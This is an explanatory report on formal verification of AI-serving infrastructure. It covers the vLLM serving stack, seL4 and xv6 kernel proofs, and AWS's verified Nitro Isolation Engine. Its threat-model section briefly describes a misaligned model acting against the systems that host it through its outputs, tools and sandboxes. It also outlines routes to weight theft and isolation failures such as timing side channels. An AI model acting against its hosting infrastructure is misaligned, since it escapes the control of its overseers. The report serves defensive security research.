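# AI-assisted formal verification of the infrastructure that frontier AI models run on

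## What does a frontier model run on, and what does it mean to prove that software correct?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. The idea is old, but it has had few large successes. The best known are seL4, an operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. Much of the reason there are so few is the labor involved. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the method's practical limits, puts the seL4 proof at 20 person-years for roughly 10,000 lines of code.

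Formal verification has entered discussions of AI security because language models have become good at writing proofs and because the software that runs frontier models, the most capable models of their time, now protects weights worth stealing. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) gathered views from more than 20 people in industry, government and research on what would most improve AI security. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance.

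### One request, from the network to the accelerator and back

A user's question reaches the data centre at a gateway. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the gateway as the control point that sends each request to a suitable server, limits how many requests a customer can make and filters what goes in and out. Operators often log prompts and answers as well. They therefore trust the gateway to decide who gets in and to handle the text of every conversation.

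The serving engine sits behind the gateway. It loads a model's weights, batches users' requests and runs the model on accelerators (chips built for this arithmetic, often graphics processors, or GPUs). The large developers mostly keep their engines private, so the example here is vLLM, an open-source engine. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes several cooperating processes. An API server receives each request and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments a language model operates on. An engine core queues the requests and selects which ones run next. Each GPU has its own worker process, which loads a share of the weights and does the computing. A server that splits one model across four GPUs runs six processes in all.

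The engine generates answers in steps. Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM* that in each step the engine picks some requests, runs the model once for all of them, appends the new tokens and checks whether any answer is complete. The API server streams the text back to the user. For speed, the engine joins different users' texts end to end into one long sequence. It keeps the conversations separate using position numbers and masks, which mark the tokens that may influence one another. Two strangers' conversations can therefore share a process and a GPU during computation, separated by index arithmetic in the serving engine. The operating system does not separate them, because it isolates processes from one another and not the data within a process.

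The worker reaches the GPU through a driver, which allocates GPU memory and launches GPU kernels, the functions that thousands of threads on the chip run at once. The driver runs with high privilege, partly inside the OS kernel, and manages the memory that holds the weights. According to vLLM's documentation, a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 810 gigabytes, or roughly 50 on each of 16 GPUs. The weights must be unencrypted while they are in use. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that running a model requires direct access to every weight, and that techniques for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical at that scale.

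Several more layers lie under the engine. It normally runs in a container, a package that holds the program with its libraries. A container runtime starts the container and sets limits on what it can reach, but the OS kernel enforces those limits, and ordinary containers on one machine all share the same OS kernel. The OS kernel is the most privileged part of the operating system and controls memory and devices, so everyone on the machine trusts it with everything the machine holds. On rented hardware, a hypervisor usually runs below the OS kernel, running several virtual machines on one computer and keeping them apart. Cohere's *Security Model*, a page on the model developer's encrypted service, states that by default the infrastructure provider, who supplies the hypervisor, can read anything in host memory. Firmware, the code that starts the machine and manages its components, is the lowest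 layer. Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most serious threats to an AI data centre, because firmware runs below the operating system and stays in place when the operating system is reinstalled.

Hardware makers have tried to shorten this list with confidential computing, which isolates a program's memory so that even the OS kernel and the hypervisor cannot read it. It also provides attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which software is running. This helps, but the program inside the protected area still decrypts the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that the program do nothing with the weights beyond what inference (running a trained model) strictly needs, a requirement well suited to formal verification. They propose that the interested parties check this by auditing the program's source code.

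The compiler, which does most of its work before a request arrives, translates source code into the instructions that the processor or accelerator executes. A compiler bug can make a program run incorrectly even when its source code is correct. According to Anthropic's account, relayed by InfoQ (2025), a latent bug in the XLA compiler for Google's TPU accelerators produced faulty code for a step called approximate top-k and affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. No attacker was involved. Anthropic also serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, each with its own compiler and drivers, so Claude runs on several different software stacks.

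### What training adds

Training uses the same lower layers but ties many more machines into a single job. The machines constantly exchange gradients, the corrections that each round of training makes to the weights. A scheduler such as SLURM or Kubernetes decides which job runs where. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. Developers therefore save checkpoints, snapshots of the training state from which a job can resume. Checkpoints make the weights harder to protect, because each full checkpoint contains a copy of them and sits in a storage system with its own software and administrators.

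Data pipelines collect, filter and tokenise the training text, and someone who can alter that text can influence the model without touching its weights. The internal network is often the least secure part of the infrastructure. vLLM's *Security* page warns that all traffic between machines in a multi-machine deployment is "insecure by default" and that operators must put the machines on an isolated network. The warning is about serving, but it covers PyTorch Distributed, which is also a standard tool for training.

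### Three adversaries and where each one starts

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety framework, which calls for safeguards that hold against malicious insiders, malicious outsiders, and misaligned models. These adversaries start with different access to the system, so they need different things from the software to cause harm.

An outside attacker can initially do only what any stranger can, which is send requests and probe network-facing services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts both amateurs and nation-states as outside attackers. It states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

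An insider is a person who misuses legitimate access to a developer's or cloud provider's systems. They start behind the gateway, perhaps with administrator rights. *OpenPcc* (2026) points out that a provider that controls both hardware and software can read all inference data in plain text, and that a cloud host can examine the memory of a customer's virtual machine.

A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend, possibly by acting against the systems that host it. It can initially act through its output and the tools, accounts and code-running sandboxes its operators have connected to that output. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human insider. This seems right for the files and accounts a model is allowed to use, but too strong for the layers beneath the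 model. A model cannot read a server's memory merely by running there, and has to act through software that carries out what it writes.

### A proof about copying bytes

A small routine can show most of what it takes to prove this software correct. The routine copies n bytes from a source into a buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) that has room for m bytes. Serving software makes copies like this all the time, for instance when text arrives from the network.

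```
i = 0
while i < n:
    buffer[i] = source[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition, which must hold before the routine starts, is that n is at most m, the source contains at least n readable bytes, and the source and buffer do not overlap. The postcondition, which must hold when the routine ends, is that the first n bytes of the buffer equal the first n bytes of the source, and no other memory has changed except the routine's own counter. Without that last clause, a routine that made the copy but also overwrote a neighbouring buffer would satisfy the specification.

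A tester might set m to 64 and sensibly try n = 0, 1, 63 and 64 with a handful of strings. But 64 bytes can take 2⁵¹² different values, and no test campaign covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Alastair Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, spent a decade on fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, because it finds real bugs in very large systems. He still accepts the old objection that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain.

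The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that i lies between 0 and n, that the first i bytes of the buffer match the source, and that nothing else has changed. It holds at the start because i is 0 and there are no bytes to match. Suppose it holds for some i below n. Since n is at most m, i is also below m, so the next write lands inside the buffer, and afterwards the invariant holds for i + 1. Each round reduces n − i by one, so the loop eventually stops with i equal to n, and at that point the invariant is the postcondition. None of these steps depends on particular values of n, m or the bytes, so the proof covers every input that satisfies the precondition without checking them one by one.

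If another part of the program violates that condition by calling the routine with n = 65 and m = 64, the theorem is still true but guarantees nothing about that call, so someone must also prove that every caller keeps n within m. Alternatively, the programmer can put the check inside the routine, so that an oversized request returns an error and leaves the buffer unchanged. The precondition then becomes weaker, and the postcondition needs a second case for the error.

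Engineers write proofs like this in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. A small program inside it, called the proof checker, examines each step and accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the author, whether a person or a language model. But as Donaldson stresses, the checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification.

### What the proof rests on

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including whatever the proof assumes. For the copy routine, it contains the proof checker, the mathematical description of the programming language, the compiler and the processor. Its size depends on how the engineers set up the proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about the compiled machine code of xv6, a small OS kernel for teaching, so the trusted base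 does not include the compiler or the original C code. It still includes a formal model of the RISC-V processor, the tool that translates the model into Rocq, the proof checker and the command that lists the proof's axioms. These components can contain errors, and the project found and fixed a bug in the processor model.

Large proofs also need a way to manage detail, and engineers usually use refinement. They first describe the copy abstractly, as a single step after which the buffer holds the right bytes. They then write a fast version that moves eight bytes at a time and handles any leftover bytes separately. A refinement proof shows that the abstract description allows every behaviour of the fast version, so whatever engineers prove about the permitted results also holds for the code. Behaviour includes what other threads can see, so if another thread can read the buffer during the copy,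 the proof must also account for a half-finished copy, which the one-step description does not allow.

Donaldson and his collaborators plan to apply refinement to inference in a project called Keystone. Their abstract description is the mathematical function that takes a model's weights and the preceding tokens and returns the next token. The implementation is a serving engine, including its batching and caching.

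Even a flawless proof of the copy routine does not rule out information leaks, misuse or hardware faults. Its postcondition does not mention timing, and because the loop runs n times, an observer with a good clock can estimate n. The running time is therefore a side channel, a path by which information leaks outside the program's stated outputs. The specification also does not restrict who may call the routine, so a thief could use it to copy a block of weights and the routine would still meet its specification. The proof assumes that the processor adds and stores correctly, but Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips escape factory testing and can return wrong arithmetic without an error signal. Full-size systems have had similar gaps. *HYDRA* (2017), a design built on seL4, lists among the assumptions of its proof at that date that the hardware meets its specification and that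 there are no timing side channels.

### "Verified" to do what?

Calling a program "verified" means little unless we know which property was proved. For example, it is easy to prove that a copy routine never writes outside its buffer if the routine copies nothing, even though such a routine doesn't do its job.

The weakest correctness property in common use is that a program never crashes. This offers little protection in a language such as C, where a program that copies 65 bytes into a 64-byte buffer often overwrites whatever is next to the buffer and continues with damaged data. Memory safety rules this out by requiring every read and write to stay within memory the program may use at that moment. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities to failures of memory safety. That figure is often cited for large C and C++ codebases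 and is probably too high for software in general, but memory safety would be worth having even if the figure were much lower.

Functional correctness further requires that the program produce the right result. The postcondition of the copy routine states this requirement. A memory-safe serving engine could still give a customer the wrong answer, as a miscompiled one did in 2025.

Isolation is the property that one program or tenant can neither read nor alter another's data except through permitted channels. It is harder to state because it compares possible runs of a system. However one tenant's secret data differs between runs, what the other tenant can observe must stay the same. Functional correctness of the parts does not guarantee this. Suppose the routine copies 10 bytes into a buffer of 64. The other 54 bytes keep their old contents, as the postcondition requires. If the system then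 hands the whole buffer to a different customer, that customer receives whatever the previous one left there. Guo and Tomlinson describe the same fault on GPUs, where memory not properly cleared after a job can expose remnants of sensitive data to the next tenant.

The ranking is rough. Memory safety does not guarantee freedom from crashes, because a memory-safe program may halt on purpose when an index is out of range, and two well-isolated tenants may both be getting wrong answers. For the three adversaries, however, isolation matters most. The guarantees that Gekker and colleagues want from formal verification are largely about isolation: an agent that can operate only within approved systems, access controls that strictly govern what a process reads or writes, and an enforced limit on how much data can leave.

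All of these are properties of the infrastructure. Researchers also try to prove properties of neural networks themselves, for example that a small change to an image cannot alter the label a classifier gives it. With a large language model, the difficulty starts before the proof, because nobody has precisely defined what "never gives harmful help" means for every possible prompt. Securing the stack does not require such a definition, because it involves only proofs about the infrastructure. Keystone's specification, for instance, takes the weights as given, so an engine that meets it will compute the next token correctly whether the model is well-behaved or misaligned.

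## What has been proved about operating-system kernels?

seL4 has the longest record of any OS kernel with a proof of its code. Its developers finished that proof, which shows that the C code meets its specification, on 29 July 2009. According to seL4's *News*, no OS kernel had one before. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does only the jobs that need full control of the hardware, such as dividing up memory, switching between running programs, passing messages and checking permissions. Drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as ordinary programs. Permissions take the form of capabilities, tokens that name an object (a page of memory, say) and what the holder may do with it.

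### From the specification down to machine code

The proof links descriptions of seL4 at several levels of detail. The abstract specification defines in logic what each system call does. An executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code implements them. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, explain, refinement proofs connect these levels. If B(X) stands for the set of behaviours X can show, the result is:

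B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

To prove one of these inclusions, engineers define a relation between the states of the detailed version and the states of the simpler one. They show that the starting states are related, and that whenever the detailed version takes a step from a related state, the simpler version has a matching step that keeps the two related. By induction, every run of the C code matches a run that the abstract specification allows. Much of the difficulty is in the relation, because it has to include every fact the C code depends on, such as the fact that a linked list in memory never loops back on itself. Every system call must preserve these facts.

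A proof about seL4's C code still relies on the compiler to translate that code correctly. Heiser (2026), a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, points out that GCC, which compiles seL4, has hundreds of thousands of lines and is likely to have bugs. GCC may also interpret C's ambiguous rules differently from the way they are interpreted in the proof. On some processors, a separate toolchain therefore proves that the compiled program refines the C code, so the compiler itself doesn't have to be trusted. The toolchain relies partly on automatic solvers, which give less assurance than Isabelle, according to seL4's own *What the Proofs Assume*.

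The security theorems build on the abstract specification. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, described them in the abstracts of the seL4 Summit 2026. Isolation consists of integrity, which restricts who can alter data, and confidentiality, which restricts who can learn it. A related theorem, availability, is that one application cannot interfere with another's access to resources.

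Refinement alone carries integrity over from the abstract specification to the C code, but not confidentiality. Suppose the specification requires only that the scheduler pick some program that is ready to run. C code that always picks the first program in the queue refines this specification, but so does C code that picks according to one bit of a tenant's secret key. The second version leaks that bit to anyone who can see which program runs when. A confidentiality proof therefore needs a specification that leaves no such choice open.

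Donaldson puts the original work at 8,700 lines of C, about 165,000 lines of Isabelle for the refinement proofs, and some 200,000 lines with frameworks, libraries and generated proofs included. That is roughly 19 lines of refinement proof per line of C. Changes also took a lot of work. When the team added reply capabilities, which let a server answer the program that called it, re-verification took about a person-year. A new kind of object can add facts to the relation, so engineers may have to repair proofs about system calls unrelated to replies.

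### What the proofs cover today

Each seL4 proof applies to a particular configuration of processor, board and options. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with later results from Proofcraft's *News* (2026). The entry for compiled RISC-V code comes from *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group that created seL4.

| Processor and options | C code correct | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled code correct |
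|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | no | no |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | yes | yes (August 2026) | no |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes (June 2026) | no | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes, without the fast path | no | no |

Small differences in configuration affect which proofs apply. The 32-bit Arm security proofs hold for a configuration without floating-point support on the Sabre Lite board. For another 32-bit configuration, with floating point on, only functional correctness has been proved. The mixed-criticality option, which helps urgent and less urgent programs share a processor, changed so much of seL4 that its proof took years. Proofcraft is now porting that proof to 64-bit Arm.

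Kernel verification is weakest on x86 processors, which many AI servers use. The x86 proof has no security theorems and does not cover the fast path (optimised code for the most frequent operations) or any support for virtual machines.

Even the best-covered configurations rest on assumptions. In the original paper, Klein and colleagues (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and proved everything else. Apart from the compiler, that list has changed little. The current proofs still assume that about 340 lines of Arm assembly are correct, and they begin after the machine has booted, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. They also assume that no device misuses direct memory access, the ability to read and write memory without going through the processor. GPUs and network cards have this ability. An IOMMU, a hardware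 unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, could enforce the assumption, but no verified configuration takes one into account.

The record since 2009 suggests that the proofs are reliable for the code they cover. The seL4 Foundation's page on seL4's proofs reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and deployment, but small defects in every class of unverified code, even within verified configurations. The release notes for seL4 16.0.0 (2026) describe two recent ones. A missing check in cache maintenance allowed a sufficiently privileged program to crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm, and one thread's value in a register on Arm processors could carry over to another thread. Both flaws affected verified configurations because the proofs assume that cache maintenance and context switching are correct. The same release fixed a more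 serious flaw, in the unverified x86 virtualisation code, that let a malicious virtual machine and its monitor run code with seL4's privileges. After Anthropic reported further issues, the developers audited the code outside the proofs for version 17.0.0.

### Several cores, and leaks through timing

None of the proofs in the table covers seL4 running on several processor cores at once, and a data-centre processor has dozens. The existing multicore version has no proof. It uses one big lock, so only one core executes seL4's code at a time. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney told the 2026 summit that this version can add around 50 per cent to the time critical operations take.

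The alternative is a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. The copies need no shared lock, and each one remains a single-core program, which makes it easier to reuse the existing proof. Someone must still prove that the copies use separate memory. Proofcraft reported progress on such a proof in April 2026, for a version with a fixed division of resources.

The confidentiality theorem covers information that passes through storage inside seL4, but not through timing. If two tenants take turns on a core, one can learn about the other from how quickly its own memory accesses finish, because the caches still hold traces of the previous tenant's work. To prevent this, an operating system has to clear all such traces from the core at each switch and start the next tenant only at a fixed time. Sison (2026) reports that the x86 and Arm processors in an earlier study had no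 way to clear much of this state, so software alone could not close some of the timing channels. His group is now working on RISC-V hardware, and by the time of the summit it had found a way to verify one key part of this protection in the C code without breaking most of seL4's existing proofs.

Information-flow protection also restricts scheduling. Proofcraft explains that until June 2026, the confidentiality proof required a timetable that was compiled into seL4 and fixed for the life of the system. Operators can now load a new timetable while the system is running, for instance to give virtual machines longer slices of processor time while they start. The slices within each timetable are still fixed. Fixed slices suit a satellite better than an inference server, where a tenant with no requests would keep processor time that another tenant could use.

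### Why Linux is a different matter

AI clusters run Linux, which keeps drivers, file systems and the network stack inside the kernel. Its source code has tens of millions of lines, mostly drivers. Any one server uses only a fraction of them, but at seL4's ratio of proof to code, even three million lines would need about 57 million lines of proof. The real figure could be much higher, because a study that Donaldson cites found that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves.

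Linux also changes too fast. A new version comes out every two months or so, usually with more than ten thousand changes. If even a few of those affected a proof as much as reply capabilities affected seL4's, people updating the proof by hand would never catch up.

Shared state may be the deepest problem. All the code inside the Linux kernel can write to the same memory, so a proof about the file system has to rule out interference from every driver. Many cores also run this code at once, often without locks. In seL4, by contrast, drivers run as ordinary programs, and the kernel's proof holds whatever a driver does, as long as its device cannot write to memory directly.

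Linux also has no complete specification of what it should do, though some of its parts have a clear job. The eBPF verifier, for example, should reject unsafe programs before they run inside the kernel. In December 2026 Anthropic published *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, for which its Claude models wrote informal correctness arguments and looked for the places where they failed. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this method exposed more than a hundred correctness violations in the eBPF verifier. One had been there since 2020 and let a local user gain higher privileges. Linux developers have been releasing fixes, but the verifier could not have been proved correct while it contained these violations.

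### Cheaper proofs

seL4's engineers wrote most of their proof by hand. A newer approach puts preconditions, postconditions and invariants into the program itself and gives the resulting formulas to an automatic solver. Verus does this for Rust, a language whose compiler already prevents two parts of a program from changing the same data at the same time. Researchers used it to build Atmosphere, a verified OS kernel presented at a systems conference in 2025. Solvers bring a maintenance problem of their own: Donaldson notes that renaming a variable can make a proof that used to succeed fail or time out.

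Language models can write many of these annotations. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tested them on proofs about Rust systems and found that success depended mostly on the model. Success rates ranged from 17 to 94 per cent across models using the same simple agent, while switching agents changed a given model's rate by at most 24 points. Proofs that needed helper lemmas, which are smaller results proved along the way, were harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 71 to 57 per cent on those proofs, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell only from 92 to 87. The developers of CortenMM, a memory-management system, have merged contributions from *KVerus* (2026), a tool that generates Verus proofs.

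Experiments on seL4 itself have been less successful, at least with the models researchers tried. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that exchanging two capabilities leaves all objects valid. Human experts proved it in three steps, each combining a standard tactic with lemmas from the project. The language model's proof failed, and the model did not correct it after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle.

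Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, with about 7 billion parameters, specifically for seL4. For each step in existing proofs, they recorded the state of the proof before and after it and had a language model explain what the step did. This produced about 200,000 training examples, from which they excluded every theorem in their test. The trained model receives a theorem with the relevant definitions and lemmas and writes the whole proof in one attempt. It proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06 per cent, by GPT-4, but on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

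The supplied lemmas make the task easier than real verification, where engineers often have to work out which lemmas they need and prove them first. *PROMISE* (2026) instead searches for a proof step by step, keeping several partial proofs as candidates and retrieving related material from the project. Its test covered 223 seL4 theorems, and the newest model tested was GPT-4.1. The choice of model mattered a lot in VeruSAGE-Bench, so these experiments probably understate what current models could do on seL4.

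The best evidence for that is the proof of xv6, the teaching OS kernel from MIT. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that two researchers, M. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich, directed Claude Code agents through the whole proof in 102 days, including the time to build the framework. Nobody had designed xv6 for verification. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, with a file system and drivers inside the kernel, as in Linux, and it runs on several cores.

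The researchers handled this concurrency by tracking ownership. Suppose a lock protects a counter. The proof maintains the following statement about the lock at all times, where P means exclusive ownership of the counter:

∃v. lock ↦ v ∗ ((v = 0 ∗ P) ∨ v = 1)

In words, the lock's memory cell contains some value v. If v is 0, the lock is free and holds P, the ownership of the counter. If v is 1, some core has taken both the lock and P. The symbol ∗ means that its two sides concern separate resources, so no two cores can own the counter at once. A proof about code that holds the lock can therefore ignore what the other cores are doing. The same rules apply to interrupts and devices, so the agents could prove one function at a time.

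The finished proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 240 for each line of xv6. That is more than ten times seL4's ratio, although the count includes the framework and some user programs, and the proof goes down to individual machine instructions. Proof length matters less when people neither write nor read the proof. People still designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate specifications, and they wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of the paper. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

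The main theorem describes what can appear on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, even if the power fails at any moment. The theorem also guarantees that an unverified program cannot corrupt the OS kernel. It does not guarantee that the system ever prints anything, and it does not yet rule out one process learning another's data, which is a serious omission for a server with several tenants. seL4's confidentiality theorem does rule out such leaks, except those through timing.

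*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one researcher directed five AI agents for five weeks. Among other things, the agents produced a small program, proved in Lean, that shares a processor between tasks. Hickey specializes in formal methods and does not argue that others would get the same result.

### Running AI workloads on a verified OS kernel

The accelerator driver is probably the hardest part. A GPU can write directly to the host's memory, so under seL4's assumptions someone must either verify the driver or confine the GPU with an IOMMU, which the proofs do not cover. Existing driver proofs are for much simpler devices. At the 2026 summit, Gus O'Hanley of the verification company Galois described a proof of an Ethernet driver. His team had to reconstruct the device's behaviour from an Intel datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW warned that datasheets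 are often wrong or incomplete. His group uses an open chip, so it can derive its specifications from the hardware design instead. GPU makers keep their designs private, so a comparable proof would need their cooperation.

Networking is further along. LionsOS, an operating system that UNSW is building on seL4, has an Ethernet system fast enough for a firewall and a web server. Researchers elsewhere have verified an implementation of UDP, a simple internet protocol. Large training runs usually need more than this. Their network cards often write straight into the memory of other machines, which raises the same problem as GPUs do.

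Serving engines and GPU libraries are also written for Linux, so most projects run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. LionsOS can already do this on x86, using virtualisation support that the proof does not cover. The company Neutrality is building a cloud platform, Atoll, that is meant to come with a proof of isolation between customers. UNSW's Carrels project is building a native alternative, a kind of container that can start, stop and move while seL4 is running, but it has only preliminary performance results.

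Existing AI software can run unchanged in a Linux guest, and seL4 can isolate that guest from other tenants. But Linux still manages the memory that holds the model's weights, so an attacker who breaks into Linux can steal them without compromising seL4. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, is trying to remove Linux by running seL4 as the guest inside a confidential virtual machine. It has gotten seL4 to boot this way on AMD hardware, but the software that serves the model would have to run without Linux.

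## What has been proved about hypervisors?

A hypervisor can keep two customers apart even if Linux hasn't been proved correct, because each customer's Linux runs in its own virtual machine and can damage only that machine. But for a long time, the hypervisors in commercial clouds were too large to verify. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, which gets around this problem. It has been generally available since June 2026 on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. InfoQ (2026) reported that these are the first machines in a major public cloud to run formally verified hypervisor isolation in production.

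Earlier proofs were often about models of hypervisors. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes a proof in Coq, now called Rocq, that no guest operating system on an idealised hypervisor can read or modify another's memory, and that no guest's behaviour depends on another's state. Another project built C models of Xen, a widely used hypervisor, and of a system called ShadowVisor. It checked that memory is separate in the starting state and stays separate after every command. These results are useful for checking a design, but the code on a real server can contain bugs that the model leaves out.

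### Taking privileges away from the hypervisor

Since 2017, the Nitro Hypervisor has separated the virtual machines that AWS rents out through its EC2 service. It also contains device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and it was not designed for verification. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the engineers put the logic that enforces isolation into a much smaller component, written in Rust. The idea goes back to 1981, when John Rushby coined the term "separation kernel" for a minimal piece of system software that enforces the boundaries between compartments and leaves every decision about them to other code.

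The design depends on how the processor finds data in memory. A program in a guest uses virtual addresses, and the guest's OS kernel keeps tables that map these to what the guest treats as physical addresses. The processor then looks up each result in a second table, the stage-two translation table, to find the real location. Every virtual machine has its own stage-two table. If a page of memory is missing from that table, no instruction in the virtual machine can reach it, so the software that writes these tables controls which memory each guest can reach.

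In a conventional hypervisor, a bug in any privileged driver could corrupt these tables. On Graviton5 machines, the Isolation Engine controls them. According to AWS's announcement to researchers, *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan 2025), the engine runs beneath the Nitro Hypervisor, which can no longer access guests directly. The hypervisor still controls when a virtual machine is created, how much memory it gets, when it runs and whether it moves to another server. For any operation that touches a guest's state, it must make a hypercall to the engine, much as an ordinary program makes a system call to an OS kernel. The engine checks every request before acting on it.

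Saidi adds in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine mediates access to processor registers and to input and output devices. A flaw in the hypervisor's scheduling code might still slow or stop a customer's machine, but it should not expose the machine's memory. The change would be worthwhile even without a proof, because far less code can now leak a customer's data.

### What the theorems state

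AWS lists four kinds of property: confidentiality and integrity, functional correctness, absence of runtime errors, and memory safety. The last three come from a single proof. For each function, the engineers wrote a contract with a precondition and a postcondition, using separation logic, the family of logics that the xv6 proof used to track ownership. The contracts require total correctness, meaning that the function always finishes and then satisfies its postcondition. A function that crashed or wrote outside its memory would violate its contract, so the proof also establishes memory safety and the absence of runtime errors.

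The proofs use weakest preconditions. For a piece of code e and a desired outcome Q, wp(e, Q) is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees Q. If e adds two unsigned 64-bit numbers x and y, for example, the condition includes x + y < 2⁶⁴, since a larger sum would overflow. To prove that a function with precondition P achieves Q, the engineers show that

P ⇒ wp(e, Q)

Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that sends the engine a request to be turned on. The processor must already be on to send the request, so the engine returns the error code AlreadyOn, and the contract requires everything else in the system to stay the same. Even this contract is long when written out, because it has to record all the checks that the request has already passed.

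Confidentiality and integrity need a different technique. The engineers wrote a more abstract description in which each hypercall is a single step, and connected it to the detailed contracts by refinement. They then proved noninterference. If s ~ t means that an observer cannot tell states s and t apart, the theorem has this form:

s ~ t ⇒ step(s) ~ step(t)

A step that set a public register based on the contents of a private one would violate this, because two states that looked the same before the step could look different after it.

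Real guests have to reveal some things, such as the contents of their own requests, so Mulligan describes the theorem as holding "up-to permitted flows of declassified information out of a guest". The list of permitted flows is probably the part of the specification that most deserves an outsider's attention, because if it allowed too much, the guest could be exposed even though the theorem was true. Under the simpler integrity theorem, operations that modify one virtual machine do not affect the private state of any other.

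The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 by the 2026 launch, a scale Amazon Science compares to that of seL4. *Isabelle/HOL*, an Amazon article about the proof assistant of that name, reports that an ordinary laptop can check a quarter of a million lines of this proof in half an hour. That should make the proof easier to maintain, since engineers can recheck all of it after each change.

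### Mapping one page of memory

A request to give a guest more memory shows how these theorems are used together. The steps are a simplified reconstruction based on AWS's descriptions of the design.

Suppose the Nitro Hypervisor has to map guest address g to physical page p for guest A. It cannot write A's stage-two table, so it makes a hypercall that specifies A, g and p. The engine checks that A exists, that g is unused and that p is free. If any check fails, it returns an error and changes nothing. Otherwise it makes sure that p holds no earlier customer's data, records A as the owner, and writes the entry from g to p into A's table. The processor then translates g to p by itself.

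Now suppose the hypervisor specifies a page that belongs to guest B, because of a bug or because an attacker controls the hypervisor. The contract requires the engine to return an error and change nothing, and functional correctness guarantees that the code follows the contract. But if the engineers had forgotten the ownership check in both the code and the contract, functional correctness would still hold, and A would receive B's page.

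The confidentiality theorem rules out a call that maps B's page p into A's table. Suppose two states differ only in what B has stored in p, so A cannot tell them apart before the call. If the call put p into A's table, A could read the page and tell them apart, which contradicts noninterference. The integrity theorem also rules out a writable mapping, because A could use it to change B's private data. The integrity theorem would not rule out a read-only mapping, which lets A read B's data but not change it, so the engine needs both theorems.

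A proof of this kind usually depends on an invariant about ownership. If pages(X) is the set of private physical pages that guest X can reach, then for any two different guests:

pages(A) ∩ pages(B) = ∅

This is true when the server starts, because there are no guests yet, and every hypercall has to keep it true. The older models of Xen and ShadowVisor used the same induction, but AWS has extended it to code that runs in its data centres.

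The invariant does not cover data left in a page when it is reassigned, like the leftover bytes in the copy routine's buffer. According to Amazon Science, the confidentiality and integrity theorems cover, among other things, the scrubbing of guest memory before reuse.

### What AWS leaves outside the proof

Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe the scope of the engine's proof in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk. The proof covers the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility calls, and part of the code that handles aborts, which are faults that occur when, for instance, a guest touches a page it does not have. It does not yet cover PCI device management, which includes devices such as GPUs and network cards, or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers device signals to guests. Saidi accordingly limits the guarantee to sequences of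 events that the verification covers. Mulligan had written more broadly in 2025 that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations".

These omissions matter out of proportion to their share of the code. The unverified functions are part of the engine and presumably run with its privileges, so a mistake in one of them could corrupt the tables that the verified functions maintain. The defects in seL4's unverified code give some reason to worry about this.

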